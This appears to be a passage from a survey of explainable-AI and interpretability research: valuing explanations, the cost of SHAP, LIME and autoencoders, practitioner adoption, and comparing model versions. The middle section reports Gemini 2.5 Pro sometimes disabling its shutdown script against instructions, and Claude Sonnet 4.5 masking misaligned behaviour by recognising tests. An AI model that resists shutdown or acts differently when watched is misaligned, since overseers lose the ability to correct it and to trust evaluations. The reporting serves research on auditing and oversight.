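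In a randomised experiment, real people who saw the trained explanations had an estimated accuracy of 63.8%, which was 8 to 13 points higher than with the alternatives, including explanations from a model trained on people's preferences. On a second task, identifying the party behind a political speech, accuracy was 61.7%, more than 10 points higher than with explanations from a model without the training. One reason for the gain was that the original explanations tended to list signs of human authorship regardless of who had written the text, and training reduced this bias.

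These results show that the training objective can make a practical difference, but it's less clear what people gained from the explanations. The reward favoured whatever features led people to the right answer, so the model may have learned to pick features that signal its verdict. If so, showing people the verdict directly might have worked better. Someone could also use the same method to train misleading explanations by reversing the labels.

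### What could an explanation be worth?

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be bad, or the task may have left no room for improvement. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to distinguish these possibilities. They start from Vaccaro and colleagues' null result, but they mistakenly describe it as covering 370 studies, when 370 is the number of effect sizes.

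Their framework begins with a decision task, which consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the utility of each action in each state. In their example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy, which has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing has a utility of 0.5 either way, so a biopsy is worthwhile if the risk of disease is above 50%.

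Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. With no information about individual patients, the best policy is never to take a biopsy, for a utility of 0.50. Now suppose a scan divides patients evenly into a group with a 70% risk and a group with a 10% risk. An ideal reasoner takes biopsies only in the high-risk group, and the average utility is

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.7 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.60.$$

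Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. For any information $V$ it is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big],$$

which means choosing the best action for each thing one might learn, then averaging over how often one learns it. No one with the same information can do better on average.

Suppose doctors who see the scan and the AI's prediction average 0.50, and adding an explanation raises their average to 0.56. The framework then gives three values.

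| Value of the explanation | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | The most anyone could gain from the information about each patient | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | How much of that gain the doctors' own decisions don't already capture | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Behavioural | How much the doctors actually improve when they see the explanation | 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06 |

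The explanation achieved 0.06 of a possible 0.10. Doctors could reach 0.56 by taking biopsies from 80% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk ones. The remaining loss would then come from missing a few biopsies in the high-risk group and taking a few unnecessary ones in the low-risk group.

To calculate the human-complementary value, we work out how well an ideal reasoner could score knowing only which patients the doctors had chosen for a biopsy. Here that score is 0.50, so the doctors' decisions provide none of the available gain. If more skilled doctors had reached 0.56 without the explanation, it could add at most 0.04.

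The theoretical value depends on the task, not the explanation. If the scan divided patients into groups with risks of 45% and 35%, the best policy would still be never to take a biopsy, because nobody's risk would be above 50%. The theoretical value would be zero, so any explanation tested on that task would look useless. Researchers could know this before recruiting any doctors.

A large improvement can also be misleading. If doctors without the explanation took biopsies from everyone, their utility would be 0.40, and a rise to 0.56 would exceed the theoretical value of the explanation. But most of that 0.16 gain would come from taking fewer biopsies overall, and telling the doctors how rare the disease is might have achieved as much. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

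### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

LIME, SHAP and similar methods calculate an explanation $z$ from a model's inputs $x$ and its prediction $\hat y$. Someone who has $x$ and $\hat y$ and unlimited ability to reason could do the calculation themselves. Learning $z$ therefore cannot change their beliefs about the state $s$:

$$p(s \mid x, \hat y, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat y), \quad\text{so}\quad R_{X,\hat Y,Z} = R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

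By the same argument, the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has all the model's inputs. Randomness in the explanation, such as LIME's variation between runs, doesn't help either, because it contains no information about the patient.

The ideal reasoner also knows exactly how every combination of inputs relates to the outcome, which no doctor does. A doctor may overlook a faint shadow on a scan until an explanation points to it. Guo and colleagues describe people who miss such details as receiving a noisier version of the information. Others judge the risks correctly but choose inconsistently, perhaps because they are in a hurry. An explanation can help them decide when to accept the model's prediction, for instance if it highlights a part of the scan that they know is irrelevant. But a person who does not know how the scan or the explanation relates to the disease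 has no basis for using the explanation, unless it directly states something like the chance that the prediction is correct.

To compare explanation methods, Guo and colleagues divide the theoretical value into the part that the explanation provides alone and the part that still requires the original information. Suppose an explanation flags half of the high-risk patients and nobody else. The remaining patients have an average risk of 30%, so a doctor who sees only the flags biopsies just the flagged quarter of patients and reaches 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55. The flags alone are worth 0.05, and the doctor must read the scans to gain the other 0.05.

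This distinction matters in a debate about whether people must be able to verify an answer from its explanation. Guo and colleagues attribute the view that they must to Fok and Weld, and disagree with it. An explanation can contain little information about the right answer and still help people make better use of what they know, for example by warning that the model is often wrong on similar cases. The outlier warning in the apartment experiment improved people's estimates in this way, without giving them a price.

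The proof assumes that the unknown state is something about the case, such as whether the patient has the disease. If the unknown is something about the model, such as whether it has a hidden motive, the model's activations can contain information that its input and output do not. Two models can give the same reply to the same prompt for different reasons. So activations could still be useful to an ideal auditor.

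### Applying the framework to real data

Guo and colleagues tried the biopsy task on real hospital records and chest X-rays, with cardiac dysfunction as the disease and blood tests as evidence. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the utility achievable without looking at individual patients. On its own, each of LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar-patient examples was worth much less than this, although the examples were worth more than LIME or SHAP.

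The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the decisions attributed to doctors captured almost none of the available gain. The researchers generated these decisions by applying simple rules to radiologists' written reports, so the result may reflect the rules more than the radiologists. They did not measure behavioural value for this task.

The researchers also had to group similar X-rays together and calculate the benchmark from the groups. Every X-ray is different, so a reasoner that treated each one separately could memorise every patient's outcome and appear perfect. Grouping loses detail that a radiologist could use when looking at the original image, so the calculated benchmark may be lower than what a skilled person could achieve.

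Two earlier experiments tested explanations with real people. In one, participants looked for fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08. Highlighting random words raised it by 0.07, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues calculate that these explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured, and argue that the framework would have predicted the failure. But they calculated this after the result was known, so a prediction made before a new experiment would be better evidence.

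The interpretability demonstration used two small language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones. A reviewer had to tell which model had written a text. The explanations described the most active features, which are components learned by a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained about 96% of the theoretical value, and more features added little. But the reviewer's accuracy rose by only 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five, so the reviewer did not use most of the available information.

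The reviewer in this demonstration was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the feature descriptions. The result shows how the framework can distinguish an uninformative explanation from one the reviewer fails to use, but it does not measure how well a human auditor would do.

All these values depend on the chosen utilities. If doing nothing had a utility of 0.2 in the original biopsy example, because missing the disease is so dangerous, a biopsy would be worthwhile at any risk above 20%, and the theoretical value of the scan would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. If doing nothing had a utility of 0.8, the scan's value would be zero, because even a 70% risk would not justify a biopsy. When people disagree about utilities, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for a range of utilities and reporting the lowest value.

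### Explanations with other purposes

People also want explanations so that they can learn, challenge a decision or hold someone responsible for it. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if the pain has another clear cause. Patients with 2 points or more go to the specialist.

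A clinic's scoring rule gives an older patient with an abnormal trace 1.5 points. When a high troponin result raises the score to 2.5, a nurse can tell the doctor exactly why the decision changed. The clinic then adds a chatbot. When the doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were normal, the chatbot answers that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues argue that the score is explainable because staff can see how each fact affects it, predict the effect of changing a fact, and dispute the rule. The chatbot's reasons are fluent, but they contain no definite claim that staff can check.

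The clinic is a thought experiment, and the apartment experiments give some reason for caution. People there could see exactly how much each bathroom added to the model's price and still missed the error, and seeing the weights made them worse at estimating prices. But transparency helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the model's faults. They knew which apartments it would misprice because they could see how much it added for a bathroom, and they point out that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box.

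Looking for faults is a decision task, so the framework can include it. Guo and colleagues describe an audit in which the state is the actual bias in a model's training data, the action is to name a bias, and the utility is 1 if the auditor names the right one. For debugging, the action is the repaired model and the utility is its accuracy on new cases.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) takes a similar approach to people who want to change an outcome. The listener chooses one factor to change and succeeds if changing it would alter the outcome. An explanation is valuable to a refused loan applicant, for example, if it makes them more likely to choose the right factor to change before reapplying. The framework can also cover learning if we count only later decisions made without help, as in the last five tasks of Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment.

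The same approach can be applied to contesting a decision, but it raises the question of whose utilities count. Suppose one refusal in ten is a mistake, an appeal takes the applicant 1 unit of effort, and winning is worth 5. Without an explanation, the average gain from an appeal is 0.5, which is less than the effort, so nobody should appeal. Now suppose explanations reveal a likely error to 8% of refused applicants, and 90% of these refusals really are mistakes. Each of those applicants can expect a net gain of 3.5 from appealing, so the explanations are worth 0.28 per refused applicant. A bank that counted only the cost of handling appeals would give the same explanations a negative value.

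Accountability is harder to include because Guo and colleagues require a true state of the world that the decision-maker is uncertain about, and a lender's legal duty to give reasons doesn't depend on any such uncertainty. An applicant who already knows why the bank refused the loan, and doesn't want to appeal or reapply, can still be entitled to hear the reason from the bank, even though the explanation would have a behavioural value of zero.

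## Why do explanation tools fail to scale or to fit into working pipelines?

A helpful explanation can still be impractical to produce. Hong and colleagues heard in 2020 that tools from academic projects had failed in practice. The causes include the amount of computation the methods require, the software that runs the models, and the way organisations divide up the work.

### The cost of SHAP and LIME

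SHAP is expensive because it averages over every order in which the features could join. For $D$ features in a set $F$, the credit for feature $j$ is its Shapley value,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(D-|S|-1)!}{D!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from a comparison group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

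Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt, and its average score is 0.60. Fixing income at this applicant's value changes the average to 0.50, fixing debt changes it to 0.40, and fixing both gives the applicant's own score, 0.35. If income is fixed first, it lowers the average by 0.10, and debt then lowers it by 0.15. If debt is fixed first, it lowers the average by 0.20, and income then lowers it by 0.05. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives −0.075 for income and −0.175 for debt, which add up to the −0.25 difference between the applicant's score and the model's average.

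Two features have four subsets, and every extra feature doubles the number. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and 200 have about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, too many for any computer to evaluate. Each $v(S)$ is also an average over the comparison group, so with 100 people in that group, an exact explanation of one decision takes about 105 million runs of a 20-feature model.

Most programs therefore sample random orders of the features. For each order, they start from a comparison applicant and switch the values one at a time to those of the real applicant, noting how the output changes at each step. With $D$ features, one order takes $D+1$ runs and gives an estimate for every feature. If a feature's contribution varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 100 samples gives a standard error of 0.005. That takes 2,100 runs for 20 features and 20,100 for 200.

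This is feasible for one applicant but not always for all of a company's decisions. The bank engineer in the 2020 interviews needed several days to rerun a model over two years of history. If the rerun took three days, all of it spent on the model's own calculations, explaining every decision in that history with 2,100 runs each would take the same machine about 17 years.

Sampling also keeps the questionable assumption that features are independent. Mixing two people's values can produce an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. The model wasn't trained on anyone like this, so its score for them is close to arbitrary, yet it counts towards the attribution. A program could instead take the missing values from people who resemble the applicant. But then someone has to estimate which values go together, and a feature the model doesn't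 use can get credit for being correlated with one that it uses.

Models built from decision trees allow a much faster exact calculation. The model's output is a sum over its trees, so the program can work out the Shapley values one tree at a time and add them up. Within a tree, it keeps count of how many subsets of each size follow each branch, and never has to list them. The work grows roughly as

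$$T \times L \times d^2$$

for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and a depth of $d$. With 500 trees, 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.15 million small steps, whether the data have 20 features or 200.

The shortcut doesn't work for neural networks. When a feature is missing, its fastest version weights each branch by the proportion of training cases that went down it, which assumes that those proportions are a sensible comparison for this applicant. Another version lets the user choose the comparison group, but needs more computation as the group grows.

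LIME runs the model far fewer times than exact SHAP does, but it makes its altered copies of the application at random, so each LIME explanation fits its weights to different copies. Suppose the weights for debt and length of residence would settle at 0.10 and 0.09 with unlimited copies, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02. LIME will then rank the two features in the wrong order in about 36% of explanations. Reducing that to 2.5% would take about 31 times as many copies. A lender that took its reasons for refusal from a single explanation could give a different main reason if it ran LIME again on the same application.

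Fixing the random seed makes every run give the same explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. The user also has to decide how similar an altered copy must be to the original to count heavily in the fit. If the model's output curves sharply near the applicant, different choices give different weights, no matter how many copies the program makes.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how both methods can handle text by removing or replacing words and seeing how the output changes. For an AI agent, the amount of computation quickly becomes large. Explaining one output with a thousand altered copies of a 100,000-token transcript would require the model to process 100 million tokens.

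### Reading the activations of a long transcript

Methods that read activations avoid these reruns, because the model computes the activations anyway. A probe is the cheapest, at one multiplication for each number in the activation. A sparse autoencoder does more work because it looks for many properties at once. From an activation $h$ it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

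where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is usually much longer than $h$, and each entry gives the strength of one learned component. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in $f$, which pushes most of them to zero. Some versions instead limit the number of active components. If training goes well, a few components, such as "Russian" or "arithmetic", account for most of each activation.

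A person or a language model labels a component by reading the passages that activate it most and describing what they have in common. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million components for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. With Llama 3.1, each label would cost less than a tenth of a cent, and this cost is paid once rather than for each new transcript.

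A natural language autoencoder, by contrast, must write about 500 new tokens for every activation. The other figures in the following comparison are assumptions: a model with 27 billion parameters, activations of 5,000 numbers from one layer, a sparse autoencoder with 100,000 components, and one multiplication per parameter for each token a model reads or writes.

| Method | Multiplications per token | For 100,000 tokens | Compared with the model reading the transcript once |
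|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5,000 | 500 million | 0.00002% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 500 million | 50 trillion | 2% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 13.5 trillion | 1.35 million trillion | 500 times |

To cover this transcript, the natural language autoencoder would write 50 million tokens, which would cost $500 at an assumed price of $10 per million. It would also be slow, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a single transcript. They also consider it infeasible to run on every token while training a large model, though they think probes and sparse autoencoders might be feasible for that.

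Training a tool to read just one layer of one model also takes substantial compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours.

Auditors can save money by sampling. Explaining 50 random tokens, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when looking for signs of test awareness, requires generating only 25,000 tokens. But if a 100,000-token transcript contains one revealing passage of 200 tokens, there is less than a 10% chance that any of the 50 will fall inside it. A probe could first scan the whole transcript and select the tokens worth explaining. This would save a lot of money, but the auditor would miss anything unrelated to the one property the probe detects.

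With sparse autoencoders, most of the work is reading the output. If 100 components are active at each token, a transcript of 100,000 tokens contains 10 million readings, many of them about punctuation or grammar. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson tried to reduce the number of readings by averaging the model's activations over each turn of a conversation and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. With 100 components active per turn, a transcript with 50 turns would have 5,000 readings.

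They compared the two kinds of autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The most active components of the ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic. The most active component of the averaged autoencoder was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what a reviewer would want to know.

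Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged a larger set of turns. It preferred the averaged components as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it used the components to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged ones and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often identified specific words. The researchers present these as early results, and no human reviewer took part.

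Averaging probably suits persistent traits better than brief events. If a component has a strength of 10 for five tokens in a turn of 1,000, and zero elsewhere, its average is only 0.05. Averaging could therefore hide a single moment of suspicion in an agent's long turn. An auditor looking for such a moment would still need readings for individual tokens, at least in the most important parts of the transcript.

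### Getting access to the activations

The table assumes that a program can access the activations, but the systems that serve language models to customers make this difficult. They process many users' requests together and merge several steps of the calculation so that the processor doesn't have to store intermediate results. A tool that retrieves those results interrupts the process. The server may also skip part of the calculation by reusing saved results when a new request begins with text it has recently processed. Most probes and autoencoders read activations that are not among the saved results, so using these tools requires running the text through the model again.

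Copying activations to another machine is slow too. With 5,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 100,000-token transcript take up a gigabyte, while the text takes up less than a megabyte. Running a probe on the server and sending back only its scores avoids the transfer, but the interpretability team has to change a system that other engineers maintain and keep fast.

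The natural language autoencoder conflicts with one way that servers save time, which is reusing stored results. According to ToolHunter, a software directory, the released code switches off this reuse when it sends prompts to SGLang, a popular open server. This is probably because every prompt contains the same words and differs only in the activation inserted among them, so a server that compared only the words could return results for the wrong activation.

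Researchers working with open models can avoid many of these problems by using software made for experiments. TransformerLens lets them record or change the activations at almost any point in a model. Early versions rebuilt each model in a common format, so every new model family required more conversion work, but later versions can wrap a model's existing code. NNsight lets researchers write a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, then run it locally or on the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service that hosts large open models. It also works with vLLM, a fast model server, which brings experiments closer to the conditions in which companies run their models.

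Neuronpedia is a website where people can try interpretability methods without installing anything. In 2026, it hosted a demonstration of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders for several open models. By October it also offered the improved Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released that method with code and ready-made lenses. An auditor could use the site to learn what the methods' outputs look like, but someone would still have to connect the methods to the auditor's own model and data.

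None of this helps a company that rents a closed model through an interface that accepts and returns only text. The company can test the model's behaviour and read whatever reasoning the developer chooses to show, but it can't train a probe without the model's activations. Releasing those activations might help rivals copy the model, so the developer could offer readings from its own probes instead. The company would have to trust probes it couldn't inspect.

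Models that use tabular data are easier to access, and the user's skills matter more. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, note that the usual explanation packages require programming and technical knowledge. They compared eight interactive tools on six features, such as explaining both single outputs and the whole model, and producing charts automatically. Google's What-If Tool, Arena and their own modelStudio had all six, but they thought the What-If Tool's interface was too complicated for non-technical users.

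modelStudio saves its charts in a single web page, so a builder can send them to a colleague who has no access to the model. This removes one obstacle to the cooperative work that Hong and colleagues describe. But the comparison covers what each tool displays. It does not cover how the tools cope with millions of records or fit into a company's existing systems, which is what the practitioners of 2020 complained about.

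### Learning to use the methods

Even with better software, people may still not know which interpretability method to use or whether to believe the result. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods. They struggled to turn a vague concern about a model into a question they could answer with one of these methods. They also depended on other people for their investigations, and their teams had no standard way of working.

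The researchers then showed seven practitioners early designs for support tools and concluded that even people who called themselves experts were "perpetual intermediates", who could benefit from regular teaching as they worked. This is plausible, since models and methods keep changing. A training course at the start of a project would soon be out of date, and a tool designed for experts may suit few users. However, all 18 participants worked for one company, so some of what they had in common may reflect that company's habits.

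Dhaini and colleagues interviewed a more varied group between December 2023 and September 2024. They contacted 94 experts in explaining language-processing models and spoke to 15 people from nine countries. Five were academics and ten worked in industry, although the paper elsewhere counts nine practitioners. The interviewees did not agree on what "explainability" meant. They mainly wanted explanations to be simple and faithful, and 11 of the 15 (73%) were dissatisfied with the methods they used. The sample is small and includes academics, so the percentage is weak evidence about industry as a whole. A major reason for the dissatisfaction was the difficulty of judging whether an explanation was any good.

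As in 2020, practitioners complained that they depended on colleagues to make sense of a model and lacked standard ways of doing so. The difficulty of evaluating explanations also resembles the banking data scientist's problem with LIME, since someone who gets different rankings from two runs has no obvious way to choose between them. But the later researchers asked different questions, and their participants worked with text, so the studies can't show whether these problems had become more or less common. It is also unclear whether complaints about data volume had eased or the researchers just asked less about them.

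### Choosing methods by what they achieve

Interpretability researchers have had similar difficulty judging their own methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They were disappointed with the progress of that work, including their own, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, agents and long chains of thought. They proposed choosing an important problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought.

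Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active components. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the components to be useful.

Nanda and colleagues learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few readable components would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. They did help researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes the people and places it has facts about from those it doesn't. The team concluded that the method was worth keeping for discovery but did not justify the effort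 the field had put into it.

They also describe a case in which they needed no special tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems and had learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Methods that read activations were expensive to use on such a large model, so the researchers began with its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

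When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then reappeared in about 8% of cases. The true rate could be different, because the correction was only partial and altering the activations may have had other effects. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than this fairly simple technique.

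The shutdown case was easy partly because Gemini's confusion was visible in its written reasoning. As less of models' reasoning appears in text, researchers will more often need to examine activations. Lindsey gave this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its focus a year later. The team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but by December 2026 it was concentrating more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations into why models had misbehaved.

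Some researchers think this change of direction gives up too much. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares ordinary experiments on a model to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small clue that can mislead, whereas a proper debugger reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it will stop working on a new kind of model.

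Gao cites much simpler explanations of small behaviours as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit (a set of connected parts inside the model) that included over two dozen attention heads. Each head had 64 channels, which makes more than 1,500 in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but in new models that the team trained to have few connections. Gao expects that the technique can extend to existing models, and describes a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, as a possible next achievement.

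According to one reply to the essay, a large model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind, and even a correct answer to one question could be incomplete unless somebody had checked the rest of the model for hidden structure that changes it. The reply also argues that the ambitious programme is hard to tell apart from the pragmatic one if the goal is only to give better answers than simpler methods do. Christopher Potts is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and can examine every part of them, and that biologists have not given up. Complete access helps with experiments, but it doesn't make the result small enough for a person to understand.

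*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, instead criticises researchers for testing interpretability methods on the same tasks as methods that look only at inputs and outputs, even though interpretability methods need more resources. It argues that researchers then keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. According to the post, natural language autoencoders fail on both task performance and understanding. That is too harsh, given their success in some audits, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular sentence in their output.

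Nanda and colleagues answer part of this criticism by allowing tasks that test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They also think some researchers should continue with basic science. But their examples measure what specialists can do with a method, and most practitioners in the adoption studies were not specialists in reading activations. To test whether a method works for people other than its inventors, researchers could ask such practitioners to find a planted fault in their own company's model, using their usual systems and a fixed budget.

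## How can two versions of a model be compared, and a fault traced to training data?

Someone who finds a fault in a model will want to know whether the previous version had it too, and what in the training data caused it. In 2020, tools gave little help with either question, and Hong and colleagues could name only one notable tool for comparing models. Their interviewees also wanted to find problems in data before training, and to learn, without building every version, how changing a model's features would affect it.

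### Updates that break what users have learned

Comparing two versions by accuracy alone can be misleading, because a more accurate version can be worse for someone who has learned where the old one was reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose model predicts which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor no longer checks.

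Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's successes that survive the update:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}.$$

Suppose the old model $h_1$ is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new model $h_2$ on 85.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
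| Old model wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 68/80, or 0.85. The update fixed 17 errors and introduced 12, which raised accuracy by five points, but most of the new model's errors are on cases where users had learned to trust the system. The new model is right on 85% of all cases, so we would also expect a score of 0.85 if the two models' errors were unrelated. This means that experience with the old model does not help users predict where the new one will succeed.

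Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with a game in which online workers and an AI labelled 150 objects as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also decline the AI's answer and have the correct one computed, which earned nothing. The AI's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about blue squares, which workers could learn from feedback. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better after updates that introduced no new errors, but when an update introduced new errors, they did worse than workers who kept the old AI throughout.

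A worker who accepts only the 80 answers that the old model in the table gets right earns $3.20 per 100 objects. After the update, a worker following the same policy accepts 68 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and earns $0.80. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would now earn $1.00.

In the game, workers gradually learned the new pattern because they found out after each object whether they had been right. A doctor may wait weeks to find out, so the harm could last longer, though a doctor can recognise some bad predictions without feedback.

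New errors are common in practice too. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. AUC rose in all six comparisons, but compatibility was between 0.40 and 0.76. Something besides a change in what the model learned probably contributed to the lowest score. If the old model was right on 80% of cases, a compatibility of 0.40 would limit the new one to 52% accuracy. AUC can still rise, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off between yes and no, and a shifted cut-off may have caused some of the new errors.

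To discourage new errors, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$L_c = L(x,y,h_2) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\,L(x,y,h_2).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]$ is 1 if the old model was right about example $x$ and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to examples the old model got right. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss on those examples doubles. If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 where the old model was wrong and 3.22 where it was right. In the experiments, the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and later ones reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a large $\lambda$ forces the new model to make predictions similar to the old one's.

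Updates to language models also introduce new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) calls these negative flips and reports rates above 60% in some cases. They were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. The rates for summarisation are harder to interpret because the quality score is continuous, so even a small drop can count as a flip. An add-on trained for compatibility reduced the flips while keeping most of the improvement. Users would also benefit from a warning about which answers had become unreliable, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that predicts this universally.

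### Describing how two language models differ

To count the new errors a model makes after an update, developers need to know the correct answers. A new version of a language model can also become curt, flatter users or use more tables, and developers won't have a test for a change they didn't anticipate. Researchers call the search for unexpected differences model diffing.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' replies. Both start from the two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the simpler method, a language model does most of the work:

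1. It reads each pair of replies and lists the differences.
2. A program groups similar differences.
3. The language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".

The other method passes all the replies through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for learned components that are active more often on one model's replies. The activations come from the reader rather than the models being compared, so this method can find only differences that appear in the text.

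Another language model then acted as a judge, checking each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis is right about which model shows it. In a test of a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, the judge saw a difference in harmful advice on only 17 prompts (3.4%), and that model was the source every time. A reviewer reading 20 random pairs of responses would have about an even chance of seeing no example.

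The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the sparse autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In the financial-advice model, only the simpler method detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

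Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Few of the prompts called for responses that would reveal the assumption, and it never appeared explicitly in the model's output.

### Comparing activations

A hidden assumption like this may still be present in the activations. But two models' activations are hard to compare directly, because the same position in each list of numbers can represent different things. A crosscoder solves this by training one sparse autoencoder on both models at once. As the models read the same text, the crosscoder describes their activations with a single list of components. Each component $i$ has a strength that both models share and a separate direction for each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which it uses to rebuild that model's activations. The relative length of the two directions,

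$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert},$$

shows how far the component belongs to one model. Equal lengths give 0.5, lengths of 9 and 1 give 0.9, and a component that only model A uses gives 1.

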